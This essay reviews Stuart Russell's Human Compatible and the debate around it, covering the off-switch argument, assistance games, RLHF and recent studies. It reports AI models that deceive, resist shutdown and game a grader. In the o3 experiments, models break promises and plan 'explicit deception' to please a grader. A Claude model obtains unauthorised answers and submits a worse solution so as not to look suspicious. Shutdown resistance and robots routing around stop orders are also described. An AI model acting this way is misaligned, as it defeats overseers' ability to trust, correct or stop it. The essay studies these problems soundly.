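About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas now have no future beyond what people allow them, because people are more intelligent. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans could keep control of their future in a world with more intelligent machines. If there were nothing more to say, he thinks, the only plausible response would be to ban the development of such machines. He recoils from that as a researcher, and he also doubts that a ban would work, because he values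 human-level AI at thousands of trillions of dollars. Much of the progress is also mathematics on whiteboards, and nobody can tell in advance which equations to forbid.

The comparison with gorillas is imperfect, because gorillas had no say in what humans would want, whereas people choose the objectives of the machines they build. Russell therefore looks for the danger in how people choose, and names it after King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and then lost his food, his drink and his family to the wish. If every machine's objectives matched what people really want, its greater intelligence would not set it against them, and the gorilla problem would go away too.

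Russell's ocean example shows how this could happen with a sensible request. Carbon dioxide from the air is making the sea more acidic, so people ask a superintelligent machine to reverse the process. The machine invents a catalyst that speeds up a chemical reaction between the sea and the air, and the oceans recover. But the reaction also uses a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

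The machine achieved a good objective, but that objective scored plans only by what they did for the sea. Suppose that ships could restore the oceans by spreading crushed limestone for a hundred years, while the catalyst would take one year. A machine that scores plans by speed would choose the catalyst even if the reaction used up all the oxygen, because oxygen isn't part of the score. A weaker machine with the same objective might never have found a catalyst. It would have sent out the ships, and everyone would have concluded that the objective was fine. This is why Russell expects a more capable machine to do more damage with the same flawed objective. People could add oxygen to the list of things to protect, but they would also have to think of everything else that a substance nobody has invented yet might change.

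Losing a quarter of the oxygen would not lead to the ending Russell describes. People at sea level would get about as much oxygen with each breath as people in Mexico City, where millions live, do now. Mexico City itself would become like a place more than 4,000 metres up. That would be a catastrophe for people in the highlands, but humanity would survive. The error barely weakens his argument, because a machine that gave oxygen no value would have no reason to stop at a quarter.

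Russell argues that a machine with a fixed goal would resist being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This is his version of the subgoal argument that Tegmark also uses. People would presumably try to switch off the ocean machine when the oxygen started to fall, and the machine can foresee this. The plan most likely to restore the sea therefore includes keeping them from noticing, or from reaching the switch.

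### Russell's answers to the sceptics

Russell devotes his sixth chapter to answering people who see nothing to worry about, and he is rude about some of them. He collects remarks by well-known AI researchers, leaving out their names to spare them. One argued that electronic calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Russell writes that he has yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk, but his replies vary in quality.

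In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, responds to the fear that AI will take people's jobs and then drive humanity extinct. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, yet people decide whether chimpanzees survive. This is a good reply because it shows that a species can be worse on some dimensions and still end up in charge. But it doesn't show which abilities put a species in charge, or that machines will have them. A machine that was brilliant at mathematics but hopeless at dealing with people, for example, might not threaten anyone.

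Others said that superhuman machines were impossible. In a report for AI100, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford University, researchers wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He also tells how Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his day, said in a speech on 11 September 1933 that anyone hoping for power from atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech at breakfast the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

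The story proves only that great experts can be wrong when they call something impossible. They can also be too optimistic. Russell himself notes that the founders of AI thought in 1956 that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems that the field was still working on in 2019. He is also a little unfair to AI100, which qualified its view with "probably", when he treats that view as a flat denial. But he needs to show only that superintelligence is possible, and he says that AI100 gave no argument or evidence against that.

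Andrew Ng, a leading expert on machine learning, said that worrying about the danger from AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell's general reply to people who think it is too soon to worry is that if astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. He replies to Ng that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already spending huge sums on more capable AI. He says a closer comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

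The asteroid comparison makes the case for early work look simpler than it was. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path and arrival date, and engineers would know what they had to deflect. In 2019 nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would look like, so researchers might have spent years on the wrong design. Russell didn't claim to know when such a machine would arrive either. He thought it quite unlikely within a few years, and according to Physics Today, he once guessed at a private meeting that it would happen in his children's lifetime. By 2026 it was no longer too soon to start the work, because researchers could study machines that did paid work on their own.

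Russell argues that people could not simply switch off a superintelligent machine, because it would already have anticipated the attempt. This is true almost by definition, so it is less useful than it looks. People will build weaker machines first, and they can switch those off and learn from what went wrong. But they can learn only from machines that misbehave visibly, and a weak machine may not do so if, like Tegmark's sheep-saving robot, it has little chance of hiding its switch.

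Some people would keep the machine on but seal it off from the world and let it only answer questions. Russell thinks such an "oracle" would still have a reason to break out, since more computing power would help it to answer, but he prefers the idea to the alternatives. In 2018 his research centre asked guests at a workshop what they would do if superintelligence were certain to arrive within ten years. He said he would persuade developers to build an oracle and hold off on machines that act in the world. Such agents are now among developers' main products. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* that Russell had a better answer to the proposal, which is that he expects almost everyone to use AI for almost everything, so sealing it all off would be about as impractical as sealing off electricity.

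### The quarrel with Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun, the best-known of the sceptics, is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique of training large networks of artificial neurons that lies behind most modern AI. He was leading AI research at Facebook when he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in Scientific American in the autumn of 2019. They argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive for domination, "any more than horns do". Russell and several other researchers debated them in public comments, and someone saved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

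Russell described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the best plan is always to press the button, even though nobody has given the robot any hatred or survival instinct. If the chance of being switched off is one in a thousand, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of fetching the coffee from 99.9% to 100%.

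Zador objected that a real robot would have to account for retaliation. If pressing the button brought a one in a hundred chance that somebody would destroy the robot before it reached the coffee, it would succeed only 990 times in 1,000, and it would do better to leave the person alone. LeCun and Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, argued that nobody would build such a robot without telling it that a life matters more than a cup of coffee, just as nobody builds a car without brakes. If the robot's penalty for harming a person were a hundred times its reward for fetching a coffee, it would never press the button.

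Russell was right about his toy problem, but LeCun was also right that no sensible engineer would write that objective. Their main disagreement was about the objectives that sensible engineers do write. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks after it saw the side effects. Russell seized on this because it meant that clever people at the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions.

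By the end they agreed on a good deal. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict everything a fixed objective will lead to, and that people must be able to change it when bad effects appear. He expected this to be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can alter a machine's objective directly, while society can influence people only through education and laws. He also suggested building machines whose only job would be to stop other machines that went wrong. He didn't explain why a machine with a reason to protect its goal, as Tegmark described, would let engineers change it.

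Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, tried to summarise the disagreement. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. The figure was Bengio's own, but his example shows how people can agree on the odds and still disagree about what to do. A one in a thousand chance of losing eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight million deaths.

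Finally, LeCun argued that no machine at the time was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance, and it then did its task and could not depart from what it had learned. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he said, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell replied that a future machine with a fixed objective will be a problem if the objective is wrong, and that people can see this without knowing how the machine will pursue it.

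### Whether machines will match human generality

David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed the book for Nature in October 2019. He praised its emphasis on ethics and its account of how people misuse AI, but he was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. He thought Russell's definition reduced intelligence to picking the right means to an end, and that Russell nearly admitted elsewhere that this was not enough. Leslie saw intelligence as part of the human condition and as demanding constant self-criticism, so he thought engineers couldn't treat it as a problem to solve.

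In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, published in the New York Times that month, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) raised a related doubt. She argued that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, in which emotions, biases and a sense of self may be part of what makes people generally intelligent. A machine with the same generality might need them too, and might then lose the speed and precision of a computer. She cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He thought perhaps not, because people can't use the fast calculations inside their own neurons to add up a grocery bill. Mitchell admitted that she couldn't prove her view, but she expected generally intelligent machines to take "many decades, if not centuries".

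Progress since then has been much faster than she expected. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

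Whoever deserves the credit, the speed bears directly on Mitchell's doubt. If all the agents worked throughout, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 years for one mathematician working 2,000 hours a year. The agents combined flexible reasoning with a computer's ability to run thousands of copies without rest. Hofstadter was partly right. Early versions of ChatGPT often got long multiplications wrong, although they ran on chips that do billions of sums a second. OpenAI got round this by letting the model write and run a program, as a person might use a calculator.

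Mathematics suits machines unusually well, however, because a proof checker can determine with certainty whether they have succeeded. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, even the best model falls short of the human professional more often than not. No machine yet has the full range of human abilities, so the objection still holds in its strict form. But it is much less reassuring than it was in 2019, when Mitchell could say that the best machines were far below people in everything except narrow fields such as chess.

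Leslie could answer that a machine that proves theorems still doesn't reflect on its own purposes. That may be true, but Russell's argument requires only a machine that is very good at finding ways to achieve its goals, and such a machine would be more dangerous if it never questioned them. Leslie thought the real control problem was reining in the people who build such machines with a mistaken idea of intelligence. Russell would probably agree with the part about the mistaken idea, since he also blames the builders' definition of intelligence.

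### Whether an intelligent machine would refuse an absurd goal

Leslie also thought Russell's examples were silly. In one, a household robot roasts the family cat to feed a hungry child. In another, a machine gives every living person tumours because that is the quickest way to test cures for cancer. Leslie wrote that one "struggles to identify any intelligence" in them. Mitchell gave a reason to doubt that an intelligent machine would act this way. In her view, a machine's goals will develop along with the rest of its intelligence, through living in human society, and common sense and social judgement will restrain how it pursues them.

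In the book, Russell answers a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Steven Pinker. A machine may understand perfectly well that people will hate what it is about to do, but nothing in the standard model makes it give that fact any weight. Russell cites Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. He points out that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to visit addresses divisible by seventeen. Ignoring other people's distress seems stupid only because most people care about it.

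This argument works better against Pinker than against Mitchell. Her claim was about how a generally intelligent machine would come to have goals, not that intelligence by itself makes a machine kind. Her account is closer to today's models than Russell's picture of an engineer inserting an objective, because the models learn first from an enormous amount of human writing. Any of them could tell an engineer that people need oxygen. She was right that they would understand such things, but we don't yet know whether they will act on what they understand.

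Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, found a way to test this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). After a model has learned from text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might end up trying to do what its developers intended or trying to get high scores from the grader. Both aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

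The researchers told them apart by changing what the model believed. They had a language model write thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They used training rather than instructions because models often recognise such instructions as a test and give the answer the testers seem to want. They then gave both copies the same coding task. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish the task only by breaking that promise.

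The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke its promise 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The effect of the model's belief about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions, and it also grew in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

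The same thing happened with choices as trivial as using single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the grader was not involved, the model's choices between the other three changed much less.

In one run, the late version recalled the leadership's view that breaking a commitment is a failure even if the task gets done. It then reasoned that the grader would only check whether the code passed its tests, called its plan "explicit deception" and went ahead. The researchers say they hand-picked this example, so it may not be typical. But Mitchell's argument implies that such cases, in which a model understands what its developers want and does something else, are unlikely. Højmark and colleagues also describe an incident from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos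 Preview. The model obtained answers it was not authorised to see and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It used a good deal of social judgement to avoid being noticed.

Unlike the product OpenAI released, the o3 versions had no safety training. They came from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The fake documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The early version broke its promise much less often after reading either set, probably because both sets stressed honesty. Pleasing a grader on a coding task is also very different from using up the world's oxygen. The experiments didn't involve a machine that was cleverer than people or had plans of its own beyond the task, so they can't show what a superintelligence would pursue. They do count against the idea that a model's goals will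 come to match its developers' wishes as it grows more capable, since the late version was better trained than the early one and more willing to go against those wishes.

There is also some evidence about the off switch. Højmark and colleagues cite *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), a paper by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish about large language models, the kind behind chatbots. The finding in its title is close to what Russell said about the coffee.

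The o3 results also count against Russell's assumption that a machine would pursue the objective its makers gave it. OpenAI rewarded o3 for doing its tasks well, but the model seems to have learned to pursue the grader's approval, a goal nobody specified. If this is common, engineers could choose a perfect objective and still get a machine that pursues something else.

### What the reviewers thought

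Most reviewers liked the book. Ian Sample in the Guardian found its argument convincing and called it the most important book on AI that year. In the Financial Times, Richard Waters praised its "bracing intellectual rigour". John Gilbey, a computer scientist reviewing it for Times Higher Education, highlighted the danger that people might hand over so much to AI that they lose the ability to manage it, even if no machine goes rogue. He noted that Russell expects the solution to be cultural rather than technical.

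James McConnachie, reviewing Human Compatible in The Times, thought it was not quite the popular book that AI urgently needed, because its technical parts were too difficult and its philosophical ones too easy. He also called it fascinating and significant, and the publisher used those words in the blurb, as reproduced by OverDrive, an e-book service for libraries. McConnachie was right about the philosophy at least some of the time. Russell is honest about consciousness, for example, but he doesn't challenge the reader when he writes that "we really do know nothing, so I'm going to say nothing".

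Mark Vernon, a psychotherapist who reviewed the book for the Church Times, made a similar point about its ending. His review, *AI and forgetting being human*, warmly recommends the book to general readers and specialists, but notes that Russell tells people they will need to become good at being human and says little about what that could involve. Vernon also came away thinking that machines more intelligent than people were unlikely this century. Russell guessed they would arrive sooner, so his careful tone may have reassured some readers more than he intended.

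Alexander thought this tone was the book's great achievement. He found Bostrom's *Superintelligence* openly weird, but he could imagine his mother reading Russell and nodding along without surprise, even though the book contains most of the same strange ideas. Russell manages this by starting with familiar technology and setting many of his examples in the home of Harriet, who owns a helpful robot called Robbie. Alexander is not a neutral judge, since Russell quotes him with approval at the end of the chapter on the sceptics.

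Alexander's one serious criticism was that Russell overstates the harm AI was already doing. Deepfakes, or realistic forged videos, had been around for a couple of years, and Alexander saw no worse result than teenagers making pornography. He thought much of the fuss about biased algorithms came from people demanding that a program satisfy several incompatible definitions of fairness at once, which humans can't do either. He also saw little evidence so far that automation was destroying jobs. He wrote that careful readers would find that Russell knows most of this, but he worried that less careful ones would come away frightened.

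Alexander was too quick to dismiss deepfake pornography, which harms the people whose faces appear in it, but he was right about the structure of the book. Russell uses worries his readers already have to prepare them for one they don't. If the present harms turn out to be smaller than he suggests, his readers will have been persuaded partly by the wrong evidence. His argument about fixed objectives doesn't depend on deepfakes or lost jobs. Social media matters more to it, because Russell presents the programs that choose what people see there as a Midas problem that has already happened.

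## Russell's remedy, a machine unsure of what people want

Russell thinks engineers will never manage to write down everything people care about. In the second half of *Human Compatible*, he proposes that they stop trying and instead build machines on three principles. A machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It is uncertain at the start what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

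Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, however far into the future, and "behaviour" to include any choice between options. His principles are advice to designers, who wouldn't program them into the machine as rules like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. The machine would contain no instruction to be humble or obedient. Russell wants its caution to come from ordinary decision-making, because a machine that doesn't know what someone wants often does better by asking.

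### Learning from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped to develop, reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by having the machine watch someone's behaviour and work out which rewards would explain it. Suppose Robbie the robot thinks that Harriet is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and that she picks her favourite nine times in ten. If she picks coffee once, the odds that she prefers it rise from even to 9 to 1, and if she picks it again, to 81 to 1.

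Robbie only watches here, and Harriet behaves as if she were alone. To fix this, Russell and his colleagues modeled the two as players in an assistance game. Both players receive the same payoff, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The payoff depends on Harriet's preferences, which she knows and Robbie doesn't.

In Russell's example, Harriet can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie, the robot, sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 45 cents to her and a staple 55. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But Robbie would infer that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth $49.50. If she makes one of each, worth $1.00, Robbie infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth $50. Making one of each lowers the value of her own output by ten cents but raises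 the value of Robbie's by fifty. They don't need to agree on a code beforehand, because the signal follows from the payoff they share.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) showed in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a robot that ignores such signals can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. Her next block can go on top or at the side. The shape she wants needs a block at the side now, but someone who wanted the other shape could start with either and would choose the side half the time. Suppose the robot starts out 75 per cent sure that she wants the other shape. If she puts her block at the side, its belief in the right shape rises from 25 per cent to only 40, so it finishes the wrong one. It also finishes the wrong one if she puts her block on top, and she has no other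 useful move.

The robot does better if it assumes that she chose her move to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape would have shown this by building upwards, so a block at the side must mean the shape she really wants. This works in one step only in games where each goal has a move that identifies it, but it shows how much the robot's success depends on its assumptions about the person.

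### Why an uncertain robot would leave its off switch alone

Russell's most important claim for assistance games is that they remove a machine's reason to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, proves a simple version of this claim. In it, a robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount U, possibly negative, to a person. The person knows U, but the robot knows only its possible values and their probabilities.

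The robot has three options. It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, leaving its off switch working. A sensible person will let the robot go ahead if U is positive and switch it off if U is negative, so she ends up with U or 0, whichever is larger. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)].

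For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average, E[max(U, 0)], is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both other options.

Suppose that U could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. Acting at once is worth +10 on average. If the robot waits, there is a 60 per cent chance that U is positive and the person lets it act, for an average of +30, and a 40 per cent chance that the person switches it off, for 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18. The extra 8 comes from preventing the bad outcomes, which have a 40 per cent chance and average −20. Russell uses the same range in chapter 8, where Robbie is deciding whether to book Harriet into an expensive hotel, and gets the same +10 and +18.

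The robot in this example gains from being switched off, because Harriet presses the switch only when the plan is bad for her. A random shutdown would give the robot no information about the plan. If lightning had an even chance of disabling it, waiting would be worth only +5, and the robot would have good reason to protect itself from the storm.

### When the robot is sure or the person makes mistakes

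The advantage of waiting disappears if the robot is certain of what Harriet wants. If Robbie knows that the hotel is worth +10, waiting is also worth +10 as long as Harriet never errs. If there is a one in a hundred chance that she will switch Robbie off by mistake, waiting is worth only 9.9, and Robbie does better to disable the switch. Robbie then has the same reason to disable its switch as the coffee robot in Russell's quarrel with LeCun, although Robbie's goal happens to be right.

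Human error matters less when the robot is very unsure of what the human wants. Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, vetoing some good hotels and approving some bad ones. With the range from −40 to +60, waiting is worth 18 − 26e, which beats the +10 from acting at once as long as she errs less than about 31 per cent of the time. But if Robbie has learned that the hotel's value lies between −5 and +60, acting at once is worth 27.5 and waiting is worth at most 27.7. An error rate of 0.7 per cent is enough to make Robbie go ahead without her.

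Sometimes this is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. Designers can't solve the problem by keeping the robot permanently unsure, because a robot that has no idea what people want can't do much for them. The result also assumes that asking doesn't inconvenience Harriet. If the time and annoyance of answering were worse for her than a loss of 8, Robbie should book the hotel without asking.

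Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, again including Russell, simulated what happens over time in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). A person who sometimes makes mistakes orders a robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot uses the orders to estimate her preferences. It served her better than a robot that obeyed every order, but only because it sometimes disobeyed. The more it learned, the less it obeyed, until it followed her orders only when they were the best ones by her own standards, which serves her well if its estimate of her preferences is right.

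### When the robot's picture of people is wrong

The robot's estimate can't be right if the truth isn't among the possibilities it considers. As Slate Star Codex recounts, Russell imagines a robot with good evidence that a person values paperclips at 80 cents each, but she values them at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot's designers assumed one price for the whole week, no amount of evidence will lead it to the right answer. On a Monday it will make 90 paperclips and value them at $72, although they are worth only $10.80 to her. If she objects, the robot can explain her objection only as a mistake.

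The designers could let the robot consider every possible pattern of prices, but then it would learn almost nothing. If she bought a paperclip at eight minutes past midnight on 14 January, the robot would learn only what she pays at that minute. Russell accepts that nobody has a working machine that handles this, though he thinks current ideas in machine learning point towards a solution.

The simulations by Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot does worse by ignoring something a person cares about than by considering something irrelevant. Robots that ignored some of what mattered to her disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes served her worse than blind obedience would have. Robots that considered irrelevant things were more obedient and still did well. The researchers also had the robot obey its first ten orders regardless, and check whether its own method would have followed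 each one if it had been the first. If it often disagreed, its picture of her was probably wrong and it should go on obeying. This helped, but the check depends on the particular way their robot made its estimates.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, attacked the result more directly. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) He gave a robot a one in ten chance of a programming slip, a plus sign in place of a minus, in the formula that turns what it knows about a person into a score. In half of all cases the risky action is worth −50 to the person, but the slip makes the robot score it as +54. The person can order a shutdown, but the robot uses the order only to work out which case it is in, and under the faulty formula the risky action looks good in both. She therefore loses 50 in one game out of twenty, or 2.5 on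 average. Since she can never gain more than 2, she expects to lose whatever orders she gives.

Carey then made the robot obey shutdown orders automatically, and the person's expected gain was 0.9. But when he gave the faulty robot a way around the place where she could stop it, the robot took that route. He concluded that a shutdown command should depend on one small piece of code that engineers can check thoroughly, rather than on the robot's whole understanding of human preferences. His argument is convincing because the proof doesn't cover cases where something else has gone wrong, which is when people most need an off switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but treats the shutdown order as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the current task.

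Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Carey's work, objected that the robot defers only while it has something to learn from the person. A superintelligence might study people until it had drawn every conclusion it could about what they want. Someone reaching for the switch would then give it no new information. If its conclusions were right, this would do no harm. But if its designers had given it a mistaken method for turning evidence into preferences, it would be confidently wrong and have no reason to let anyone stop it.

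Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded part of this in 2016. In their game the person is the robot's only source of information, and they noted that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, find out for itself and then decide. Their partial answer was that a person may know facts the robot lacks. Even if Robbie knew Harriet's tastes perfectly, it would have reason to listen if she had just heard that the hotel had burned down.

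### When the robot knows things the person doesn't

The robot may also know facts that the person lacks, and a superintelligence surely would. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, worked out what follows, with Russell again a co-author. In one of their examples a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the robot doesn't. The robot has some code that works on only one version, and it knows which, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

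| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, she can't tell which code it has. She should refuse if her computer runs the old version, where running the code averages −1, and agree if it runs the new one, where it averages +2. This gives an average of 1 over all four cases. They do better if the robot runs old-version code without asking, because that code can at worst fail harmlessly, and asks only about new-version code. When it asks, she then knows which code it has, and the average rises to 1.75. So the best robot bypasses her half the time, even though they want the same thing and neither makes mistakes.

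Garber and colleagues proved that a robot can always safely defer to a person who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer to a person if it knows everything they know. They also found that giving the person more information can make the robot defer less. These results are awkward for Russell because he wanted a guarantee that would hold for machines much cleverer than people, and those machines are the most likely to know things people don't.

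The proof also assumes a machine that already tries to satisfy human preferences. Building one is a difficult open problem, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out in proposing a way to make a machine with any goal accept changes to that goal. The o3 experiments illustrate the difficulty, since training seems to have produced a model that pursued its grader's approval. Russell's principles describe the machine that engineers should want, but not how to be sure that training has produced it.

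### How training from human feedback compares

Developers don't train today's leading models on assistance games. They use automatic graders, like o3's, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers usually assume that the chance of someone preferring an answer depends on how far its score exceeds the other's. In the standard formula, an answer that scores one point higher has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Developers then train the main model to write answers that score highly.

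RLHF partly resembles Russell's plan, because the reward model infers the objective from people's choices. But once the reward model is finished, its scores become a fixed objective for the model in training. *RewardUQ* (2026) warns that a model can optimize flawed scores far beyond what people intended. Russell argues that the field confuses a reward signal with the reward itself. Slate Star Codex illustrates this with a robot that earns its reward when its owner says thank you. A weak robot does the chores, but a strong one holds the owner at gunpoint until he has said it a million times. In an assistance game, his thanks would be evidence that he is pleased, so thanks given at gunpoint would be worthless.

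Researchers are trying to bring uncertainty into RLHF. *RewardUQ* compares reward models that also estimate the uncertainty of their scores, so that training can avoid answers whose high scores rest on little evidence. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* lists using such estimates among the significant remaining challenges. Even if this work succeeds, the uncertainty will be in the training process, whereas Russell wants the finished machine to be unsure what the person in front of it wants.

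### Assistance games outside the textbook

For years, researchers had solved assistance games only with about ten possible goals or fewer, such as which kind of fruit someone wanted to collect. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, also including Russell, built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house from blocks without being able to see the person's plan. Both gain a point for each correct move by either of them and lose a point for each wrong one.

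A standard reinforcement-learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. The assistant did a little better when the researchers rewarded it only for blocks it placed itself. They warned that this could be dangerous, since it might give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead. Their own method adapted AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess. The assistant learned to predict both the finished house and the person's next move, and used these predictions to plan.

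They first tested it with a simulated builder, modelled on recordings of five people. The builder's moves fell from 245 to 179 per house, and the assistant built 26 per cent of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3 per cent and reduced the builder's moves by about four. Then 16 people each built houses alone, with each assistant, and with an expert human helper. They rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the human 4.0. The new assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

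This was an advance, because nearly everyone had thought assistance games too hard to solve at this scale. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their assistant with one trained by RLHF, which suits Minecraft badly because a single action, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge. The houses also came from the same collection as those used in training, so the plan always resembled ones the assistant had learned to expect. The experiment therefore didn't test the weekday-paperclip problem, and the assistant had no off switch to protect.

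Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to language models in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their model lists its guesses about what a user wants and weights each one by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's likely answers to a question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. As in the hotel example, it compares asking with acting now, but it also counts the burden of asking and asks only if the expected improvement is larger.

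On household tasks, the method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specially to ask them, which satisfied 44 per cent. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the method often answered without asking. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the harder they reasoned, which suggests that greater ability doesn't by itself make a model check what people want. However, another language model simulated all the users.

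In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as short requests. They then trained a small language model to question a simulated user who knew the full description, and rewarded it for the share of hidden details it recovered. When 76 people used the trained model in 456 sessions to reproduce a reference image, they got significantly closer than with the untrained model, in less time and with fewer questions. The researchers don't call this an assistance game, but it has the same structure, because only one side knows the goal and the reward depends on it. The training relied on a complete written description of each image, and nobody has such a description of all of a person's preferences.

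In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, studied a person and an assistant who play many rounds together and have to learn each other's habits as they go. They gave the first efficient methods with a guarantee, which is that in the long run the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee more unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised programs could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The guarantee covers preferences that change from round to round, but not preferences that change in response to what the assistant does.

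## Suleyman's The Coming Wave and the spread of technology no one can contain

Russell's plan works only if the people who build powerful machines agree to build them his way. Mustafa Suleyman doubts that any such agreement would hold, and most of *The Coming Wave* explains why. He worries more about the wrong people using AI than about AI disobeying people. Shapiro (2023) pointed out in the Guardian's *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review* that the book is not about the threat from superintelligence. Suleyman thinks AI that is merely clever will do enough damage, because it will quickly give many people powers they are not ready for.

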